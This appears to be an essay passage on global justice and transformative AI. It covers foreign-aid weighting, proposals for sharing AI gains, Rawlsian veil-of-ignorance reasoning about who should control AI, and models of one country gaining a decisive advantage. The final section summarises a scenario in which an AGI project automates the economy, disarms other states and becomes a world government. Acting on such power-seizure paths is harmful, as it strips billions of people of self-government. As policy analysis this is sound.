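These numbers are easy to over-interpret. The calculation yields the weight on foreigners multiplied by the share of aid that arrives. If donors expect 95 percent of their aid to Ethiopia to be wasted, the implied weight on an Ethiopian rises to about one hundredth. A later abstract, quoted in *Allocating global aid to maximize utility*, adds a free-rider problem, in which each donor may care about Ethiopians but still hope that another country will pay. The model also includes extra concern for people with low welfare, much as a prioritarian would. With a weaker version of that concern, the weight on an Indian rises from 0.35 percent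 to about 2.4 percent. Because money does more good in poor countries under the model, small gifts to the poorest people automatically imply the greatest indifference.

Even so, the gap between $16,432 and $33 is hard to explain with these corrections. Waste could explain it only if nearly all the money were lost. On the simple formula used above, a transfer from the American to the Kenyan does more good than harm unless at least 97.5 percent of it is lost on the way at an eta of 1, or 99.6 percent at an eta of 1.5. American governments evidently put a low value on helping people in the poorest countries, though they might show them more consideration in other policies, such as trade.

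### When a small share would be enough

Transformative AI might make this stinginess matter less. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a world in which machines do nearly all the work and output grows enormously. They calculate that paying each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion. That would be 5 percent of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion, 75 times its 2017 level, or roughly 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries.

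That takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence and explore what would follow, so the calculation shows what such growth would make affordable, not that it will happen.

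They argue that in a world that rich, the most important thing is that everyone powerful gives something. If 0.1 percent of one state's income could give everyone on earth an excellent life, whether the state gave 0 or 0.1 percent would matter far more than whether it gave 1 or 10 percent. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

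A government could give foreigners very little weight and still have reason to share its gains from AI. Suppose that a country with 4 percent of the world's people earned nearly all of the $6 quadrillion, while everyone else stayed on $2,000 each. Giving away 5 percent of its income would lower its citizens' welfare by about 0.05 units each, at an eta of 1. Each foreigner's income would rise to $40,000, a gain of about 3 units, and there are 24 foreigners for every citizen. The government would refuse only if it counted each citizen at least 1,400 times or so as heavily as a foreigner. Even the tiny weight that Kopczuk and colleagues infer for an Indian, discussed earlier, is large enough to justify giving.

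The argument gives people in poor countries a strong reason to want a guaranteed share, but it also weakens one objection to unipolar control, since a single dominant power with a little generosity could end poverty. Bostrom and colleagues accept this. They describe two ways of securing a minimally generous future: many actors with some influence each, or one extremely powerful actor that is slightly generous. American aid in 1998 was 0.10 percent of national income, the same share as in their example. If the economy grew large enough for that share to suffice, the United States could abolish poverty without becoming more generous than it was then. But paying everyone $40,000 out of 0.1 percent of output would require an economy fifty times larger than paying it out of 5 percent would.

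In the $6 quadrillion world, average income is $800,000. At an eta of 1, raising a person's income from $2,000 to $40,000 adds as much welfare as raising it from $40,000 to $800,000, because each step multiplies income by 20. A foreigner who starts at $2,000 and receives only the $40,000 floor would then get half the welfare gain that equal shares would bring her. At an eta of 1.5, she would get about 82 percent of it. So "something and not nothing" is a good summary if eta is high, or if what people most need has a natural limit, like enough food or a cure for malaria. If eta is close to 1, the size of the share remains a serious question even in a very rich world.

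Relying on one giver is also risky, because if it gives nothing, nobody else can make up the difference. With five equally rich powers, there are more chances that one will pay, but a lone giver would have to spend 25 percent of its income to fund the same floor.

### Where the gains are going so far

The world is far below that level of output, and the early evidence is mostly about who uses AI and who owns it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found that use of its AI per person rises strongly with national income. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, and Canada 2.9 times. People in high-use countries applied it to a wider range of work, including science and education. In low-use countries, a larger share of use was for coding, and people more often handed over whole tasks instead of working through them with the AI.

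These figures cover one company's products and measure use, which may be a poor guide to benefit. A clinic with one good diagnostic tool could gain more than an office where many people use AI to edit emails. Anthropic says only that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poor countries to catch up if productivity gains are larger where people use it more. Electricity and the internal combustion engine also raised living standards in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries while the gap between countries widened.

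Poor countries could also lose income they already have. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may undo development strategies built on cheap labour. For example, firms move call centres to poor countries because wages are low there. If software can answer the calls for less, firms have no reason to move, and those countries lose a route by which others grew rich. The paper also notes that poorer countries may be less exposed to automation in the short run, because AI can do fewer of their jobs today, but that they have less of the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI.

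Where the profits from AI go depends on who owns it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute North" of countries that have AI chips under their own jurisdiction and a "Compute South" that must rent them. Most companies building frontier models are also based in a handful of rich countries, whose governments can tax them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) builds a model in which foreigners may own some of the AI working inside a country. In its equations for inequality among that country's people, income that goes to foreign owners is treated the same as income that an autonomous AI keeps. In both cases, the AI works in the country but its citizens don't receive the income.

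That result follows from how the model defines ownership, so it can't be used to estimate how large the outflow will be. But it shows why ordinary welfare policy may not be enough. Kenya can tax rich Kenyans to help poor ones, but if most of the new income belongs to shareholders in California, there may be little in Kenya to redistribute.

### Proposals for sharing them

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI where people use it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies already count them for billing. A tax on usage could give revenue to a government that has no chips or AI companies of its own. But the seller may raise its price to cover the tax, in which case a hospital in Nairobi pays it and Kenya collects the money from its own hospital instead of the foreign seller. The country gains most when the seller's profit margins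 are high enough to absorb the tax.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI developer would promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of the world's output. The promise has a low expected cost now, because any one company will probably never earn that much. The proposal depends on companies volunteering and on a court being able to enforce the promise against a company that has become one of the richest organisations in history.

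Governments could make a similar bargain. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows for certain who will build the most advanced AI, and that most people would prefer a secure moderate income to a small chance of a vast one. It therefore makes sense to agree beforehand to share the gains, just as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. As a country pulls ahead and becomes more confident of winning, it has less reason to sign.

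They also give a reason for sharing that does not depend on eta. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI will bear part of the risk if someone builds a dangerous system, so fairness requires that she receive some of the benefit if it goes well. She would have this claim even if she were rich, and so does everyone else the builders put at risk.

The American and Chinese offers are modest by these standards. Exported AI products and training places may help poor countries considerably, but neither gives them a claim on the profits.

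### Growth, cheap services and dependence

In Kopczuk and colleagues' model of a world income tax, average hours of work fell by more than half, mostly in poor countries, but average consumption, adjusted for local prices, barely changed. The median person's consumption rose from about $1,600 to $6,200. The model doesn't bear out economists' long-standing worry that heavy redistribution makes everybody poorer, but it covers a single point in time and leaves out the effect on investment and future growth.

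That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose that sharing doubles a poor country's income immediately but permanently slows its yearly growth from 10 percent to 9 percent. After about 76 years, its people would be poorer than if they had received nothing. An impartialist who cares about future generations has to take this seriously. But the objection holds only if the slowdown lasts and the faster growth would have reached the poor country. A levy that applies only to extreme profits should also discourage less investment than one that applies to every sale. And Bostrom and colleagues note that if machines come to do most of the work, a guaranteed income no longer threatens output by tempting people to stop working.

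Another objection is that AI companies already share the gains, without any transfer, by selling useful services cheaply. This is partly true. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites research finding that machine translation makes it easier for small firms to sell abroad. National income figures may also miss much of what a free tutor or medical adviser is worth to someone who could never have paid for a human one. But a service at $20 a month takes 0.3 percent of an $80,000 annual income and 12 percent of a $2,000 one, which may partly explain why use follows income so closely. Falling prices help a Kenyan as a customer, but they can also hurt her if she used to earn her living doing what the software now does.

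Critics have long complained that transfers don't work, or that they leave people dependent. *The Hidden Samaritan Contest* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2025) cites Peter Bauer's charge that aid takes money from taxpayers in rich countries and gives it to governments in poor ones. Donors may also expect favours in return. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, thinks that aid makes little difference to the economies of middle-income countries but remains vital in the poorest. Some aid plainly works. VoxDev, a site that reports on development research, describes a study in which Kartini Shastry and Daniel Tortorice found that Gavi, an international vaccine programme, cut child deaths from the diseases its vaccines target by one for every 1,000 live births over 20 years.

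Very large transfers could still do harm. In the world-tax model, the transfers lead people in poor countries to work less, so they produce fewer services that can't be imported, such as haircuts and house repairs. The price of these services rises twentyfold in India, and the general cost of living more than doubles, so each dollar from abroad buys less. The money still does far more good in India than in America, but the difference is smaller than the simple ratio implies.

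Dependence on the giver is a separate problem that more money doesn't solve. A country that lives on a yearly payment from the leading AI power will hesitate to oppose that power at the United Nations. Shares in AI companies would be safer than an allowance, because no one in Washington or Beijing would have to renew the dividends each year. But a government with a decisive strategic advantage could still confiscate the shares, and no one outside the country could stop it.

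## Choosing who controls AI without knowing one's nationality

What people receive from AI depends on who controls it. An American and a Kenyan will probably disagree about who that should be, and each will find it hard to separate what is fair from what suits her own country. The philosopher John Rawls designed a thought experiment for such disagreements, though he objected to applying it to the whole world at once.

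### Who stands behind the veil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own class, talents or beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be a cleaner or a banker has no reason to rig the rules for bankers. Rawls argues that these people would protect equal basic liberties first, then allow economic inequalities only if the worst-off group benefited from them.

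Everyone in this first meeting belongs to one country. For relations between countries, Rawls imagined a second meeting, whose delegates represent whole peoples. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), they agree on eight rules, including that peoples must respect one another's independence and equality, keep treaties, fight only in self-defence, honour human rights, and help societies too burdened to govern themselves decently. The delegates don't know how large, rich or powerful their own people is, yet they set no general limit on inequality between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that this is because each delegate knows their people has enough to govern itself well and needs no more.

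Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought the veil of ignorance should hide nationality too. Beitz argued that Rawls's principles apply wherever people cooperate under common rules, and that trade and politics have made this cooperation global. The people choosing therefore can't assume they belong to any particular country. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), he says Americans owe a Mexican some justification for having much better prospects than hers merely because they were born on the other side of a line.

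Miller's point that an unchosen fact can still be morally relevant counts against Pogge's version, so Beitz's is safer to rely on. Brian Barry objected to Beitz's version that trade alone doesn't make people partners in a common enterprise, since the spice trade never united East and West. But control of transformative AI would go far beyond trade. Pogge complains that the present world order denies members of different peoples roughly equal chances to influence the transnational decisions that shape their lives. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could make most of those decisions alone, and everyone would have to live with them. That seems a sufficient reason to put everyone behind the veil.

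### The odds of being an outsider

Suppose a person understands politics, economics and AI but doesn't know who she is. She has an equal chance of being any of the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive, and she must choose whether one state controls AI or several share control.

| Where she turns out to live | People | Her chance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 345 million | 4.2% |
| China | about 1.4 billion | 17% |
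| Anywhere else | about 6.5 billion | 79% |

She has about a 96 percent chance of being a foreigner if she chooses American control, and an 83 percent chance if she chooses Chinese control. The chance that she is neither American nor Chinese is nearly four in five.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of an AI revolution. It might concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, or it might reshuffle them so that different people hold them. They remark that people who want to help the poor for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and wouldn't be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich. The same reasoning applies to power. If Chinese dominance replaced American dominance, more people would live in the controlling state, but most of humanity would still live outside it.

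Limiting the veil of ignorance to people now alive is a choice that excludes animals and future generations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might be a cow. They may also forget that they could be born in 2150, under institutions that an earlier generation locked in.

### Average welfare or the worst position

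The economist John Harsanyi thought that the chooser should treat her situation as a gamble and pick the option with the highest expected welfare. If she has an equal chance of being each of N people, whose welfare levels are u₁ to u_N, her expected welfare is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

This is average welfare. As long as both options have the same population, she will rank them as a utilitarian would, even if she cares only about herself.

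Rawls's choosers follow a different rule, called maximin. They look at the worst position under each option and choose the option whose worst position is best. Rawls thought this made sense when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and might otherwise end up in an intolerable position. Harsanyi objected that a New Yorker following maximin would stay in a dreary, badly paid job because the flight to a better one in Chicago might crash.

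The choice about AI has features that suit both Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's. The chooser can work out her odds of being American from population figures, and Harsanyi's rule uses those odds, though Rawls would have hidden them from her. Rawls's rule suits the choice because she has no reliable way to calculate whether a dominant state would still be decent after fifty years without rivals, and the loss if it weren't could be intolerable.

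Suppose that shared control gives everyone the same welfare, while control by one state makes its citizens better off and foreigners worse off. Harsanyi's rule then favours the single state only if

(each citizen's gain) / (each foreigner's loss) > (number of foreigners) / (number of citizens)

The right-hand side is about 23 for the United States and about 5 for China, so each American would have to gain more than 23 times what each foreigner lost. Under maximin, the citizens' gain doesn't count, so any loss to foreigners is enough to rule out national priority.

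The next table uses invented welfare figures, which already allow for the fact that an extra dollar does less for the rich.

| American control | Shared control | Harsanyi's rule picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans 100, others 40 (average 42.5) | Everyone 60 | Shared | Shared |
| Americans 100, others 59 (average 60.7) | Everyone 60 | American | Shared |
| Americans 100, others 50 (average 52.1) | 95% of people 70, the rest 10 (average 67) | Shared | American |
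| Americans 100, others 65 (average 66.5) | Everyone 60 | American | American |

In the second row, a large gain for Americans outweighs a tiny loss for everyone else, and Harsanyi accepts this outcome while Rawls rejects it. In the third row, shared control leaves one person in twenty in a war zone that none of the powers will police. Rawls's maximin rule then favours the dominant state because it would stop the war, even though most people would be worse off. Rawls's caution therefore does not always favour several powers over one.

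Both rules depend heavily on how foreigners would fare. Foreigners account for 96 percent of the average under American control, so even very large benefits to Americans can offset only slight harm to everybody else.

### Power over one life or over ten

Being an outsider may lower a person's welfare more than being an insider raises it. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of no power. Both options give a person power over one life on average, so anyone who prefers the certain one must value power over ten lives less than ten times as much as power over her own.

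American control is a riskier gamble for the chooser. She has about a 4 percent chance of being American and a 96 percent chance of being from another country. The United States would have power over about 24 people for each of its citizens.

Even the winners would get much less than this suggests. An American has one vote among many millions, and a Chinese citizen can't vote out her country's leaders. Officials, and perhaps a few company executives, would hold nearly all the power. But the losers might not lose everything. A dominant state could leave a Kenyan free to choose her work, her religion and her husband, and she would then keep most of what people want from power over their own lives.

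Bostrom and colleagues present the claim as plausible, without survey evidence. It seems right for typical people, but the few who would enjoy ruling ten lives, or ten billion, may be unusually eager to seek that power.

Their conclusion also concerns individuals rather than states, since they want each person to keep a decent degree of control over her own life, for example through rights that nobody can take away. Five powers could check one another abroad while each used AI to control its people at home. They warn that automated surveillance might let a regime survive without support from either the public or the elite. A single dominant power could in principle protect everyone's rights better than five such regimes would. The argument therefore supports shared control only to the extent that having rivals makes rights harder to take away.

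Bostrom and colleagues cite the two main human rights covenants, which nearly every state has ratified, as evidence that the world agrees on such rights. When they wrote, China had not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States had not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

### Payment for danger

The Azerbaijani girl's claim to a share of AI's benefits is based on the risk she bears. Bostrom and colleagues generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others' activities impose on them, whether or not harm occurs, and especially when no one could pay them afterwards.

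A simple calculation shows how much she might be owed. Let p be the chance that a project kills her, L the welfare she would lose by dying, and B the benefit she gets if it succeeds. She can enjoy B only if she survives, so she breaks even when

(1 − p) × B = p × L, or B = pL / (1 − p)

If she has sixty good years ahead of her, she would need a benefit worth about seven extra months of good life to offset a 1 percent risk of death. She would need nearly seven extra years to offset a 10 percent risk, and another sixty to offset a 50 percent risk. Cheap software would not compensate her if the state providing it also exposed her to a 50 percent risk of death.

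Someone behind the veil would want a rule like this, since she would probably live outside the country that created the risk she bears. Bostrom and colleagues caution that innovators will innovate too little if they have to pay for the dangers they create but get no credit for the benefits they spread. A malaria cure that reached Azerbaijan should therefore count towards the girl's payment.

Compensation still gives her no say. A state could pay every foreigner in full and still decide alone how much danger to create. *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (Pogge, 2004) helps explain why this matters. It argues that the original position considers only how people fare and ignores how others treat them. To the person behind the veil, a death caused by a government's AI is as bad as a death from a disease that the government failed to cure. But citizens share responsibility for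 what their government does, and they have reason to give more weight to harm it inflicts than to harm it fails to prevent. If Pogge is right, the veil understates the case against a state that gambles with foreigners' lives, even when the gamble benefits those foreigners on average.

### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed partly about what people behind a veil would choose, which researchers can test. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bonus for every tree. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

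Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help their group. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards. A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, shows that those who chose before learning their field had an almost 75 percent likelihood of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

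The veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3 in the first study, by 2.6 and 2.2 in two much larger ones, and by 4.5 in a fourth, where participants knew they were playing with bots. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. People may need to read a description of the principles to treat the choice as a moral one.

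After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked her to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have gained by switching. In the second study, 66 percent of them kept to their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. People who had first chosen the biggest total harvest were about as likely to keep to their choice whether they had made it behind the veil (29 percent) or knowing their position (33 percent).

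Fairness seems to have guided the participants more than caution about risk. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for less than 7 percent. This fits poorly with Harsanyi's account, in which the chooser is a gambler, and with defenses of maximin simply as a way of playing safe.

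But these participants had only two principles to choose from. In an older experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered groups of five students four ways of distributing income. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues report in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) that 23 of the 34 groups agreed to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls expected, and only one chose to maximise the average with no conditions. Seven couldn't agree.

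Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, and 29 of 33 groups chose the same compromise. But when they used Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models. When they wrote the agents' personas in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English. The agents had no income to lose, so these results are not evidence of what people want. They do suggest that if a government sought an impartial verdict from an AI system, the verdict might depend on whose system it used.

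Participants in these experiments did not choose who should control AI. The harvesting assistant followed its assigned principle, and no player could seize it, turn it against the others or start a war over it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that later studies test what happens when one of the parties owns the AI, which would come closer to the present question. The stakes were a bonus of £1.50, and the first three studies, which supplied four-fifths of the participants, recruited only UK residents. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called their study "only a part of the puzzle". Gabriel had argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for different kinds of AI, just as they would for individuals, companies and states.

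Governments also know which country they govern, so they most resemble the participants who knew their field before choosing. Gabriel and McKee report that these participants tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. The resemblance is loose, because a government has treaties, allies and voters to consider, but it gives little reason to expect governments to behave as though they were behind a veil.

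### Would she prefer a benevolent hegemon?

A person behind the veil might fear having several AI powers more than having one. Bostrom and colleagues describe developers who neglect safety because they are racing, and a "doomsday device" that becomes cheap to build once somebody has invented it. They think it may be worth giving some actor a decisive strategic advantage so that it can stabilise the world when cooperation is about to fail catastrophically. That actor might take charge of the dangerous technology, or watch others closely enough to prevent its destructive use. This is a serious argument for letting one actor dominate, and it appears in a paper that also warns against losing power over one's own life.

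If she could be sure that the hegemon would treat foreigners better than shared control would, she should choose the hegemon under either rule, as in the last row of the table. But she can choose only who gets power, not whether they will be benevolent, so she must predict how the people who hold it, and their successors, will behave when nobody can remove them.

Opponents of world government have long worried that a global authority might become a tyranny that no one could escape, make humanity serve the authority's interests, and provoke endless civil wars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls this the "tyranny argument" and traces it to Immanuel Kant and Kenneth Waltz. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that a world federation remained Kant's ideal, contrary to the standard reading that he rejected it as dangerous and unrealistic. A federation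 could at least give a Kenyan a vote, while one nation's dominance would bring the danger of tyranny without giving her one.

Maximin doesn't settle whether one power or several should control AI, because permanent tyranny and human extinction are possible either way, so the worst outcomes may be equally bad. Harsanyi's rule requires probabilities, which can't be derived from the veil of ignorance.

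She may also have a third option, in which several states give a joint institution the authority to shut down dangerous projects. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that some "actor or actors" be able to stabilise the world in an emergency, and the states could meet this requirement as long as they could agree to use the institution in time. Their need to agree is a real weakness, which a supporter of the hegemon will point out.

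### If states were the parties

Chen (2023), in *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, identifies two reasons Rawls seated peoples rather than persons at the international meeting. Treating everyone in the world as free and equal assumes a liberal idea that some decent societies don't share, and Rawls feared that liberal countries would use it to justify pushing others towards liberalism. His defenders Leif Wenar and Amy Eckert add that states have been the main actors in world politics since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Even human rights treaties depend on states to carry them out.

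Chen answers that someone can accept the procedure without accepting liberal conclusions from it. Chen also finds the idea of free and equal persons in the constitutions of leading states from several civilisations. A constitution is weak evidence of how a government behaves, but it makes the idea harder for that government to dismiss as foreign. Pogge objects that Rawls leaves individual interests out altogether. Rawls himself describes his international position as "fair to peoples and not to individual persons".

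This dispute matters a great deal for world poverty and much less for the control of AI. The United Nations has 193 member states, so a delegate who didn't know which one she represented would have about a 0.5 percent chance of speaking for the dominant one. Rawls's delegates care above all about their people's independence and equality, and another state with a decisive strategic advantage could take both away. Rawls also accepted that inequality is unjust when it has unjust effects on relations among peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap in wealth so deep that peoples can't negotiate treaties as equals, and an equally deep gap in AI would have the same effect.

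An American hawk might point out that Rawls admits only "well-ordered" peoples and excludes, among others, aggressive "outlaw states". If China were an outlaw state, liberal peoples could arm themselves against it, but Rawls's rules would still limit them to self-defence. Peru and Kenya would need a separate reason to accept American dominance over them.

### Agreements that nobody made

Even if everyone behind a veil of ignorance would choose shared control of AI, nobody has made that choice. Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, if you would have lent me your car last week, I still can't take it today without asking.

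A related complaint is that the veil abstracts too far from real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, grants that this has some merit but defends the veil as a way to notice how our own concerns bias us. The argument about AI relies only on this use of the veil, not on any claim that American or Chinese officials have broken a promise. If they would reject one country's dominance without knowing whether they would be its citizens, they need a better defence of that dominance than the expectation that they will be.

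Dworkin's objection is much more damaging to a government that treats hypothetical consent as permission to take control, since that government is overriding foreigners it could have asked. A government that gives up dominance because foreigners would refuse it takes nothing from them.

Asking people for their consent may become harder. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum summary of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, future AI might be able to persuade anyone of anything, so a person's consent might count only if she had her own AI adviser. A dominant state could use such a system to persuade billions of people to sincerely accept its rule. Their agreement would count only if their advisers came from a source that state didn't control.

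## Comparing one dominant power with shared control

Someone behind the veil of ignorance can't choose between one dominant power and several until she has estimated how each is likely to turn out. A simple model shows which estimates she needs. Let b be the chance that a power with unipolar control governs well for everyone. G is the value of the world if it does, B is the value if it doesn't, and S is the expected value of the world under shared control. All these values count everyone's welfare equally, and 0 stands for a world no better than an empty one. The expected value of dominance is

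bG + (1 − b)B

which is greater than S only if

b > (S − B) / (G − B)

Suppose G is 1, B is 0.2 and S is 0.7. The threshold is then 0.5 / 0.8, so dominance is better only if the dominant power has more than a 62.5 percent chance of governing well. These values are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Change | Chance of governing well that dominance needs |
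|---|---|
| None (G = 1, B = 0.2, S = 0.7) | 62.5% |
| Shared control goes better (S = 0.9) | 87.5% |
| Shared control goes worse (S = 0.5) | 37.5% |
| Bad dominance is milder (B = 0.5) | 40% |
| Bad dominance is worse than an empty world (B = −1) | 85% |
| Good dominance is twice as good (G = 2) | about 28% |
| Good dominance is barely better than sharing (G = 0.8) | about 83% |

If shared control would be better than dominance by even a good power, no amount of benevolence would make dominance preferable. But any dominant power would be preferable to shared control if shared control would be worse than dominance by a bad power, as Thomas Hobbes thought life without a sovereign was.

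### Whether one power can pull far ahead

Conquest is the familiar route to dominance. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could get there through economic growth alone. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.) Economies have mostly grown exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. AGI might change this, because an economy could turn its output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and so pay for more workers. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, and the larger of two economies would also be the faster-growing one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

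Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k is how strongly size speeds up growth. Take k = 0.01 and two economies with starting sizes of 2 and 1. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. In year 50 the equation gives it infinite output, so it can only describe a period before growth meets physical limits.

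Trade weakens the argument, since countries that trade freely grow roughly together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it, so a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks this could happen. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden break might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a leader could separate gradually, or accept the loss if its economy were doubling every year.

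Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting foreign technology. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that answered better when it had longer to reason, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Companies would also earn the most from AI by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave both the robots and the means of making more in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by American companies.

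Speed could help the leader stay ahead of copiers. If copying a machine takes six months and the leader replaces its designs every month, the copy is out of date before it is finished. But if the copiers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's, they will work faster too.

People might also be afraid to form a bloc because some members could later exclude the others. If 51 out of 100 people with equal wealth can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could prevent its regions from splitting off.

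He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian states. Such a lead could become permanent if the country expanded into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed the solar system's energy while it was ahead could stay ahead even after others matched its technology.

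Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treats the same question with a model of two blocs. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead feeds on itself so strongly that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter. The model tracks gaps in the quality of each bloc's AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in its computing hardware. The gap in quality changes as follows:

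change in quality gap = head start + λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in use)

The lead shrinks through copying if λ is negative and grows by itself if λ is positive, as in an intelligence explosion. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely.

Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran simulations with many parameter values. The blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

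These shares depend on how Sytsma sampled λ, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five-eighths of the runs had a self-feeding lead built in, and 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps came from those runs. Only about 5 percent of the runs with a negative λ produced such a gap. Someone who expects copying to outweigh the leader's advantage can accept the whole model and still expect convergence. The simulations also assume that AI can do any job a person can, and they leave out alliances and most political responses.

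The follower's chance of stopping the process also depends on λ. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion, starting when the leader was already five times richer. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where λ was negative and 12 percent of cases where it was positive. Countries that want to preserve shared control may therefore have to act while the gap still looks unimportant.

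Being much richer than a nuclear-armed rival does not necessarily let a country control it. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani point out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still can't dictate to Russia on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. A leading power could try to overcome a rival's deterrent by finding its weapons, intercepting its missiles, or cutting the links its government uses to order a launch. But any such attempt would have to be almost perfect, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could nevertheless let one power disarm the others.

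Even if Pimpale is wrong, a leader that could never give orders to Russia might still give them to most of the world's countries, which, like Kenya and Peru, have no nuclear weapons. Those countries would have little reason to call the result shared control.

Since dominance may be out of reach, a state really chooses whether to try for it. Let d be the chance that the attempt succeeds and F the value of the world if it fails, perhaps after a war or with an angry rival in front. Trying is better than sharing only if

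d × [bG + (1 − b)B] + (1 − d)F > S

Under the starting values, if the chance of success is 50 percent and F is 0.5, b has to exceed 87.5 percent instead of 62.5 percent. If F is 0.4, trying for dominance is no better than sharing control, even for a power that is certain to govern well. This comparison assumes that a state that doesn't try for dominance can share control, but a rival's own bid for dominance could make sharing impossible.

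### What a dominant power could do

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions the system follows. If AGI then led rapidly to superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

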